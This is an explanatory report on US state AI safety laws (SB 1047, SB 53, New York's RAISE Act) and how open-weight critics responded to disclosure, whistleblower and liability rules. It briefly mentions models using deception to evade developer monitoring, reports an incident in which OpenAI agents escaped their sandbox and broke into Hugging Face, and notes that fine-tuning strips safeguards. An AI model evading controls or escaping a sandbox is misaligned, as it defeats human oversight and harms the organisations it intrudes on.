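# Disclosure rules, whistleblower protection and liability: can AI safety advocates and open-source critics agree on them?

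## Who are the open-source critics, and what does each kind of rule ask of a developer?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so every request goes through the developer. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and OpenAI in the United States have published the weights of some of their models. People often call such models "open source", even though the developer may not have published the training data or code.

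In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing very large models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. AI safety organisations sponsored it, open-source and digital-rights groups objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California has since enacted SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act, which mainly require the largest developers to publish and report safety information. Whether the two sides could agree on rules like these, on protecting employees who report dangers, or on making developers liable for harm depends on why the critics opposed SB 1047. They may have objected to regulation in general, or only to holding developers responsible for things they cannot control.

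### A release that nobody can undo

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, but went back to the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if it stopped distributing the files.

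The developer also does not control downstream use, meaning what other people do with the model or a modified copy of it. Anyone who holds the weights can switch off the filters that came with them. Fine-tuning, a round of further training on new examples, can remove the model's own refusals, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled. Fine-tuning also takes far less data than the original training. In its analysis of SB 1047, a California State Assembly committee compared leaked figures for GPT-4 with OpenAI's own guidance on fine-tuning. By those figures, training the model took about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and starting to change its behaviour takes about 200,000. That is a 65-million-fold difference, though the leaked figure may be wrong. Since the modified copies run on other people's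 machines, the developer usually cannot see what they do.

Hardly anyone disputes this. The signers of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open models, concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. People disagree about what follows from it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats irreversibility as the reason that everything a developer does before release matters so much. The letter's signers argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a single company would miss.

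Critics of SB 1047 argued against holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2024), wrote in a letter on the bill that developers "cannot control the actions of the people who use their models". Mozilla (2024) and two co-signers compared the developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will type a ransom note on it. The comparison is right about the lack of control, but it understates the stakes, because a word processor gives a kidnapper no expertise, whereas the lawmakers had in mind models that might give expert help with a biological weapon.

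*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) makes a more careful version of the argument. It argues that duties over downstream use are "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to meet, but it also calls on them to be transparent about which safety practices they follow and which they leave to others. Someone who accepts both points has reason to oppose SB 1047 and welcome a disclosure law.

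### Four groups of critics

The organisations that have objected to these bills on behalf of open models or digital freedom have different interests, so one organisation's position is poor evidence of the others'.

Community bodies and open-model platforms are closest to the people who build and share models. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains and publishes open models, and Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts open models. On 8 August 2024, the three sent a joint letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. They supported the aim of responsible development and praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, but wanted changes to the bill's "fundamental structure".

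Digital-rights groups are concerned with civil liberties. EFF is a San Francisco non-profit with more than 30,000 donors, and Oakland Privacy is a Californian group that campaigns against surveillance. Neither develops frontier models, so none of the rules discussed here would bind them. In its March 2024 letter, which does not mention open source, EFF objected to vague definitions, criminal penalties for wrong predictions, records that cloud companies would have to keep on their customers, and officials' power to demand a model's shutdown.

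The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies and institutions that speaks for open source. IBM and Meta launched it with over 50 founding members and collaborators, including AMD, Intel, Oracle, Harvard and Yale (ITPro, *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?*). The AI Alliance (2025) wrote to New York's legislative leaders against the RAISE Act "as representatives of the open source AI community". That phrase covers both Meta, which has published large models of its own, and university laboratories that could never afford to train one.

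Trade associations and investors cite open source as one of several objections. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, and so did the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with over $35 billion in committed capital and stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, opened its letter to Wiener with a list of seven objections to the bill. The treatment of open-source models came last, after startups, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vagueness and the shutdown requirement. In New York the firm backs the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and had spent over $100,000 on digital advertising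 against the RAISE Act and other New York bills.

These groups overlap. Hugging Face signed the community letter with Mozilla and also belongs to the AI Alliance. The Alliance signed its letter on the RAISE Act only in its own name, so Hugging Face's membership doesn't prove that it agreed with every line. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face also signed Microsoft's open letter of July 2026, alongside IBM, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the American Innovators Network. OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are closed, signed it too, but EFF and Oakland Privacy did not.

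### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

- 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047 early in the year, the legislature passes it by 29 August, and Newsom vetoes it in September.
- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act, and on 27 March 2026 an amendment to it, with effect from 1 January 2027.

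*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, gives the New York dates. The amendment repealed the text that the legislature had passed in June 2025 and replaced it, as the bill published by the New York State Senate shows. The objections in the AI Alliance's letter of 10 June 2025, and most others on record from that year, therefore concern wording that is no longer law. Illinois has since followed with its own disclosure law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

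### What each kind of rule asks

A release restriction forbids training or releasing a model unless the developer meets a condition. The strictest form is a licence, which the developer must obtain from the state before training or release. Other release restrictions require no permit. SB 1047, for example, would have left developers to assess their own models and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk, with penalties if they got it wrong.

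A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish or report information about a model, its risks or its incidents, but doesn't prescribe a safety outcome. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) singles out two of the last decisions before an open release: which channel to release through, from restricted access for researchers to fully open weights, and what documentation to publish with the model. A disclosure duty governs the documentation, whereas a release restriction can take the choice of channel away from the developer.

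SB 53 is mostly of this kind. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which requires a frontier developer (one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations) to publish a report on a new model before or when it releases the model. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties.

New York's registration rule has the form of a licence but is in substance a disclosure duty. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the section gives officials no ground for refusing one because a model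 is dangerous.

Whistleblower protection bars a developer from silencing or punishing employees who report dangers or violations. It governs the developer as an employer, so it works the same way whether the developer keeps a model's weights private or releases them.

Ex post liability is the legal responsibility to pay for harm after it has happened. Much of it exists without any AI statute. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists negligence, which is failure to take due care; product liability for defective designs; and strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, for abnormally dangerous activities. Courts have not settled how these doctrines apply to an open release. If a criminal modified the model after release, a victim may find it hard to show that the developer caused the harm. Lawsuits also cannot stop a release in advance. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave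 existing remedies in place. A fine for failing to file a report differs from ex post liability because it enforces the disclosure duty and can apply even if nobody was harmed.

| Instrument | When it binds | Whom it binds | Can an open-weight developer comply after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Before training or release | The developer, with the state deciding | Only if the licence carries no continuing duty; revoking it recalls no copies |
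| Other release restriction | Before release, on a safety finding | The developer, often judging its own model | Not if the duty extends to modified copies |
| Disclosure duty | At release, at regular intervals and after incidents | The developer | Yes, for what it knows; it cannot report misuse that it cannot see |
| Whistleblower protection | Throughout employment | The developer as employer | Yes; openness makes no difference |
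| Ex post liability | After harm | Whomever a court or statute holds responsible | It can pay or insure, but cannot repair the copies already in use |

### What would count as agreement

The last column suggests that the critics object to a rule to the extent that it holds a developer responsible for how others use its model. If so, they should oppose release restrictions most and whistleblower protection hardly at all. They should have little objection to disclosure duties as long as developers only have to disclose what they know. Liability should divide them, depending on how far a court would hold the developer responsible for a stranger's misuse. EFF's 2024 letter gives this hypothesis some support, since EFF called risk assessment by developers "good practice" that "should be standard" but rejected punishment for wrong forecasts.

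Some critics may instead object to the burden of any regulation, in which case they will fight disclosure too. The AI Alliance described the reporting rules in the RAISE Act as "layers of busy work", which sounds more like an objection to that burden than a worry about downstream use. Digital-rights groups may have free-speech and privacy reasons to oppose even a disclosure duty that any open-weight developer could meet.

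Opposition to SB 1047 is not enough to show which of these explanations is right, because the bill combined the release restriction with whistleblower protections and a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An organisation may have opposed the bill without objecting to the whistleblower protections or the reporting duty. The later laws separate these kinds of rule better.

Endorsement means a registered position in favour of a measure (one listed by a legislative committee) or a public statement supporting it. Praise for one clause in a letter against a bill counts as endorsement of that clause only. Opposition means a registered position against the measure or a public call to reject or veto it. Both kinds of record are necessary because committee lists can miss public critics. Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, the AI Alliance and Andreessen Horowitz all publicly criticised SB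 1047, but none of them appears in the Assembly committee's lists on the bill.

The same lists put EFF and Oakland Privacy under "support if amended". The amendment EFF wanted would have refocused the bill on the public computing cluster, so EFF was not close to agreeing with the bill as it stood. Readers need the letter behind a conditional position to tell how much the group wanted to change.

Silence is the hardest response to interpret. Mozilla and its co-signers raised four complaints about SB 1047 in August 2024 but did not mention its whistleblower protections. They may have approved of them, had no view, or had no room to discuss them. When an organisation that fought the previous bill is silent on the new one, that suggests it minds the new one less, since it has shown it will write letters. But a legislator who counted that silence as support could lose it at the next amendment.

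## Why did these groups object to SB 1047?

SB 1047 changed substantially during 2024, so its critics were responding to different versions. EFF's *S.B. 1047* (2024), its letter of 26 March, addresses a version that required developers to certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote on 8 August, a week before Wiener dropped that penalty and several other provisions. Mozilla (2024) issued another statement after the legislature passed the amended bill on 29 August.

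### What the bill asked of developers

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A developer could not release such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition excluded harm done with information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

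The bill contained the ban from March onwards, but the proof of safety it required changed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the text of 20 March. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability, even after other people had modified it. The developer certified any such determination to the state. Without one, it could still train the model, but it needed a written safety protocol, strong cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down, and it had to stop if an unreasonable risk remained.

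By July, the bill required every covered developer to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. The final text instead required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law.

| Provision | Text of 20 March | Texts of June and July | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| What the developer must show | Positive safety determination, or safeguards in its place | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
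| Shutdown capability | The model and its copies | The model, and modified copies that the developer controls | Only models and copies that the developer controls |
| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no criminal penalty |
| Customer identification by computing clusters | Required | Required | Required |
| Official power over computing thresholds | None | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 | Government Operations Agency, with approval from a Board of Frontier Models |
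| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% | The same | 10% of the cost of computing, then 30% |

The final text of SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first violation at $10 million for a model with $100 million in computing costs. The state's Attorney General could seek the penalty only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Developers also had to publish a redacted safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year.

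### Vouching for what strangers will do

EFF's position on SB 1047 was "support if amended", on the condition that the bill be cut down to CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, with no duties on developers. EFF headed its letter "As amended 3/26/24", but LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) lists amendments on 20 March and 8 April and none between them, so EFF was almost certainly commenting on the 20 March text.

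EFF objected most sharply to criminal penalties for developers whose safety determinations turned out wrong, but it overstated the danger. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that perjury means deliberately lying to the government, which excludes honest mistakes. The March text also excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. EFF fairly replied that problems might take longer to appear. The grace period also did little for open-weight developers, who could not recall copies already downloaded.

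The letter's objection to vague wording was stronger. The March text defined a safety incident partly as a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", without explaining what made behaviour unsafe or a sequence sustained. EFF also asked who would decide which unlisted threats were of "comparable severity" to the listed ones. It feared that only the richest companies could work out how to comply. By June, Wiener had removed the undefined wording about incidents, but the catch-all for comparable harms stayed in the bill to the end.

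EFF argued that a developer cannot simply build a safe model, using an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment, so a model can refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. The example is a sound objection to any rule that expects a model to recognise bad intentions, but a weaker one to SB 1047, whose thresholds were mass casualties and half a billion dollars of damage.

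Mozilla and its co-signers made a narrower version of the same objection. When they wrote, the current version of the bill was that of 3 July, going by the dates in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. It defined reasonable assurance partly as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty", and they asked the legislature to spell out what it did require. They also objected that a developer had to identify tests sufficient to give this assurance about modified copies as well as the original. They argued that responsibility should depend on each party's ability to cause or prevent harm.

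A committee that strongly favoured the bill had the same doubt, so the fault was probably real. Under the June text, whoever fine-tuned a model became responsible for it only if they used at least 3×10^25 operations. Below that line, the original developer remained responsible, even if someone else had retrained the model with nearly a third of the minimum computing that brought a model under the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) concedes about the original developer's duty, "It is not clear that this is possible."

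### Power over thresholds, customers and computers

The committee addressed this by letting a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, adjust both computing thresholds from 2027. If evidence showed that a little fine-tuning could make a safe model dangerous, the Division could lower the threshold at which responsibility passed to the fine-tuner. Mozilla and its co-signers then objected that this power was too broad. They expected startups, researchers and universities to train models above the current threshold soon.

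That fear was hard to justify for models trained from scratch. The bill covered them only if the computing cost more than $100 million, and officials could not change that figure. As computing became cheaper, more models would have fallen below it and outside the law. Fine-tuners had more reason to worry, since the June text set no minimum cost for them and the Division could have lowered their threshold. Wiener added a $10 million minimum in August.

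Mozilla nevertheless returned to the thresholds in its statement on the final bill, complaining that the Board of Frontier Models would oversee them without any requirement to update them "as AI proves safe". The final text did require officials to update the thresholds yearly and to consider input from the open-source community, among others. But it did not require them to raise the thresholds when large models proved harmless, which was what Mozilla wanted. Mozilla also warned that the bill would concentrate AI in a few large companies and make it less safe. It asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives", which was in effect a request for a veto, though it did not use the word.

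Mozilla may also have had a broader objection. In IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, Mozilla's representative Burke argues for addressing AI harms as they arise. That is an argument against most preventive rules, so better wording about modified copies would not satisfy someone who holds this view.

EFF objected to the bill's rules for companies that ran large computing clusters. These companies would have had to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, record how the customer paid, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the customer's computing down. EFF saw these rules as a threat to privacy and an opening for "troublesome government control" over models with lawful uses. This objection would apply equally if every developer kept its models closed.

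The final bill partly addressed this objection. Cluster operators could accept a company's contact details in place of an individual's. According to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, the Attorney General would receive records of what operators had done to comply, not the customer records themselves. But operators still had to keep customers' IP addresses and the times of each access, and be able to shut customers down.

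### Where the critics kept quiet

| Provision | EFF, 26 March | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, 8 August | Mozilla, after 29 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | No comment | No comment | No comment |
| Proof of safety | Attacks | Attacks | No comment |
| Shutdown | Attacks, as a duty on computing clusters | No comment | No comment |
| Perjury | Attacks | No comment | Already gone |
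| Customer identification | Attacks | No comment | No comment |
| Official power over thresholds | Not yet in the bill | Attacks | Attacks |
| Civil penalties | No comment | No comment | No comment |
| Incident reporting | Attacks the definition of an incident | No comment | No comment |
| Definition of open-source AI | No comment | Attacks as too narrow | Already gone |
| CalCompute | Praises | Praises | No comment |
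| Whistleblower protection | No comment | No comment | No comment |

None of the three documents mentions the release ban, but EFF and the August signers objected to the proof a developer needed before release. For a developer that cannot supply that proof, the requirement has much the same effect as a ban. The documents contain no objection to incident reporting itself, though EFF asked what counted as an incident.

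The bill included whistleblower protection on all three dates. The March text already covered employees who told the Attorney General about suspected violations. CalMatters reported in August that lawmakers had since widened it, on the Assembly privacy committee's recommendation, to cover employees who report a model capable of critical harm even if nobody has broken a law. The August signers were therefore responding to a stronger clause than EFF was, and they still did not object to it.

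These groups' silence about the whistleblower protections is weak evidence that they approved of them, because large companies that opposed the bill were also quiet. According to CalMatters, Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their lengthy letters against it. Objecting that summer would have been awkward, because Vox had recently reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements or forfeit stock options worth as much as millions of dollars.

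### What the sponsors conceded

Wiener and the bill's sponsors, three advocacy groups led by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, responded to critics by both explaining and changing the bill. In his open letter of 20 May, Wiener listed ideas he had rejected as too harsh, including a state licence, automatic liability for damage and lawsuits by members of the public. He also wrote that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models". But the bill did forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

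The clearest concession to open source was a narrower shutdown requirement. The Senate Judiciary Committee had described the March requirement as the ability to stop a model and all its copies "on all computers and storage devices", which nobody can do with an open-weight model. Wiener said he had always meant the duty to end once a model left the developer's possession, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported his promise to make this clear. The final text limits a "full shutdown" to training and to copies that the developer controls. Wiener repeated the point to Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Neither EFF nor the August signers had complained about open copies, so this change could not have won them over.

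The amendments of 15 August brought the bill closer to what these groups had asked for. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that Wiener removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, and added the cost threshold for fine-tuning. Lying to the state would now carry a civil penalty (Fortune, 2024). Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund credited the changes to talks with industry, academic and open-source groups (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*). They also benefited the AI company Anthropic, which had asked for the Division to be removed. The final text doesn't define an open-source model, so the complaint that the definition was too narrow no longer applied. Mozilla thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes".

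Responsibility for modified copies was harder to settle. *Setting the Record Straight*, the supporters' reply to House Democrats, explains that under the amended bill, a developer who spent more than $10 million on substantial fine-tuning became responsible for the result. Anyone who spent less had no duties. This protected hobbyists and small firms that build on open models, but it did little for the company that released the weights. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would usually have remained responsible in the cases that mattered most.

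The bill's wording leaves some doubt even about that. Read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude cheap modifications. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* treats any modified version as a derivative. A cautious developer could not have relied on the exclusion, because it had to consider fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards in its tests anyway.

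The two sides still disagreed about dangerous open models. If a developer's tests showed that its model, with its safeguards removed, could give serious help with a biological weapon, reasonable care might require the developer to keep the weights private. The bill's supporters would say that this was the law's purpose. Its critics could answer that it made a developer's right to publish depend on what strangers might do. In its statement on a possible veto, the AI Alliance said it still had the concerns about open-source development that it had raised in May.

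### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 without mentioning open source. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored where people used a model and would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

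Newsom's reasons fit poorly with those of the open-source critics. Mozilla feared that the thresholds would eventually cover too many developers, whereas Newsom complained that they missed small models. A law based on his reasoning could have covered far more of the open-source community than SB 1047. He was closer to EFF, which had argued that focusing on catastrophe drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. In his veto message, he cited over a dozen bills he had signed in the previous month to address specific, known risks.

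Newsom vetoed the bill but was open to other safety regulation. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences, and that California might need to act without Congress, provided it relied on evidence. Wiener responded that the veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough (joint release from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024)). He added that he would work with the governor's AI safety working group in the next year's session.

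## What must a developer disclose under SB 53, and does it matter if the model is open?

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI, and Wiener based SB 53 on the group's June 2025 report. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), does not ban releasing a dangerous model, require proof of safety or impose a shutdown duty. It mentions open source only once, in a list of groups whose views a state department must consider before recommending changes to the law's definitions.

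As written, SB 53 imposes the same duties on a developer whether or not it shares a model's weights. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other ...", which fits publishing weights at least as well as selling access. A developer's duties depend on how much computing it has used and how much it earns.

### From the safety framework to the fine

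A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Risk from information that people can already find elsewhere does not count.

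The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors and its security for "unreleased model weights". The word "unreleased" helps open developers because it means that publishing weights doesn't count as a security failure. The law doesn't prescribe specific thresholds or mitigations. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* states that frameworks must include independent assessments, but the law only requires a developer to describe its approach to such assessments.

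SB 53 is more than a disclosure law because a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and California can enforce that commitment. OpenAI can change the commitment if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because developers write their own frameworks, an open-weight developer can limit its promises to those it can keep. It can promise to test how a model behaves after fine-tuning, but it should not promise to cut off people who misuse a downloaded copy.

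Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in the model card or system card, the technical description that companies commonly publish with a model.

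Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. Because they cover internal use, the duty is the same whether or not the developer later publishes the weights.

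All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
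- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke it.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The enacted text gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, whereas the synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) counts the 15 days from the incident itself. The enacted wording helps open-weight developers most, because they may never learn what somebody did with a downloaded copy, and the law does not require them to check.

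The committee's summary also gives only one of the law's two definitions of a critical safety incident. The other, in the chapter on whistleblowers, covers any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) and includes weight thefts that damage only property. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives this broader definition, which is correct for its subject but would mislead anyone checking what a company must report. For example, a theft of weights that cost a company millions of dollars but injured nobody would meet the whistleblower definition without triggering the duty to report.

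Incident reports go to the state and are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary with anonymised figures. Because SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly, it did not require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

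The law also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, though the Institute for Law & AI describes this as a duty on large developers. Large developers must also avoid misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation. An open-weight developer that claimed its safeguards could withstand fine-tuning would still need reasonable grounds for saying so.

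Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require any official to approve redactions, and companies were unsure how to use this freedom. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) lists protecting trade secrets among their difficulties.

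Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Violations include missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own framework. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

Smaller frontier developers have duties under SB 53, but the penalty section applies only to large ones, so the law sets no fine for a smaller developer that ignores its duties. The Attorney General might still sue that developer under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices.

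### What the legislature took out

Earlier versions of SB 53 were much stricter. Lawmakers changed the bill to address the opposition's concerns, according to the committee's September analysis, which lists the changes.

| Subject | Earlier version | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
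| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Assessments of internal-use risk | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Changes to who is covered | By the Attorney General | By the legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Incidents | Some reportable without harm | Harm required, except for deception by a model |

These amendments helped closed developers at least as much as open ones. Without audits and public assessments of internal use, outsiders depend more on what each company chooses to write. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows frontier AI bills through June 2026, found the same pattern across the states, where stricter bills failed and modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

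Another amendment matters more for open models because it excluded foundation models below the computing threshold, even if their developer is otherwise covered. A large frontier developer can therefore publish the weights of a smaller model without filing anything about it under SB 53.

### Three open-weight developers

SB 53 imposes no requirements on a developer that has never used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, however much it earns. Most open-weight developers are probably below this threshold. Engineers commonly estimate training computing as six operations per active parameter per token, where active parameters are the ones a model uses for any single token. For example, *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. By this estimate, it would reach 10^26 operations only after training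 on about 160 trillion tokens, some 12 times the leaked figure for GPT-4. The estimate leaves out some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which counts towards the legal total and is harder to calculate.

SB 53 places general duties on a developer that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, even if it and its affiliates earn less than $500 million a year. Such a developer could be a well-funded startup or, in principle, a non-profit laboratory. It must publish the basic transparency report, report incidents it discovers, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* also distinguishes these general duties from the additional ones on large developers. An open-weight developer could write the basic report in an afternoon, since it requires no safety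 test.

The third developer is above both thresholds and has every duty in the law.

| Duty | Below 10^26 operations | Above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | Above both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | No | No | Yes |
| Basic transparency report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published summaries of risk assessments | No | No | Yes |
| Internal-use summaries to the state | No | No | Yes |
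| Incident reports | No | Yes | Yes |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

If a stranger downloads the third developer's model, trains away its refusals and posts the result online, the original developer need not publish another transparency report, because that duty applies only to its own deployments. The stranger normally has no disclosure duties either, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of the threshold of 10^26 operations.

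The wording is less clear for a company that adds a long training run to someone else's open model. A model's total includes both the original run and later modifications, so the finished model could pass 10^26 operations even if the second company did only part of the training. The law refers to the computing power "the person" has used, which suggests that only the company's own share counts, but a cautious company would want a lawyer's opinion.

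If someone else modifies a model, the original developer could gain one new duty, which is to report incidents involving the modified copy. For example, if someone used the copy in an attack that killed more than 50 people, the developer would probably have to report the attack after learning of it. This is uncertain because the duty covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's own frontier models, and the law does not make clear whether a copy modified by someone else still counts as one. The category for unauthorised modification would rarely apply to open models, because an open licence permits most modifications in advance.

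Even then, SB 53 would require the developer to report what it knew. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 imposes no duty of care over modified copies unless the developer has written one into its framework.

### Who is covered

New York's law will require developers to register, but SB 53 does not, so the public has no official list of the developers it covers. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they have used, and outside estimates differ widely.

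The Institute for Law & AI wrote that, as of 26 January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and that only OpenAI was a large one. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as developers governed by Californian and European rules. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covered five to eight companies, including Meta and Microsoft. But Brookings also stated that no existing model met the 10^26 threshold, which would mean the law covered hardly anyone, so its list is weak evidence about any particular company.

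The institute's estimate was too low, even for January. It counted only companies whose computing was publicly known, but the law applies whether or not the public knows the figure. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 that described how it assesses its own "frontier models". A company has little reason to accept binding duties that don't apply to it, so the framework is better evidence that the law covers Anthropic than an outsider's guess about its computing.

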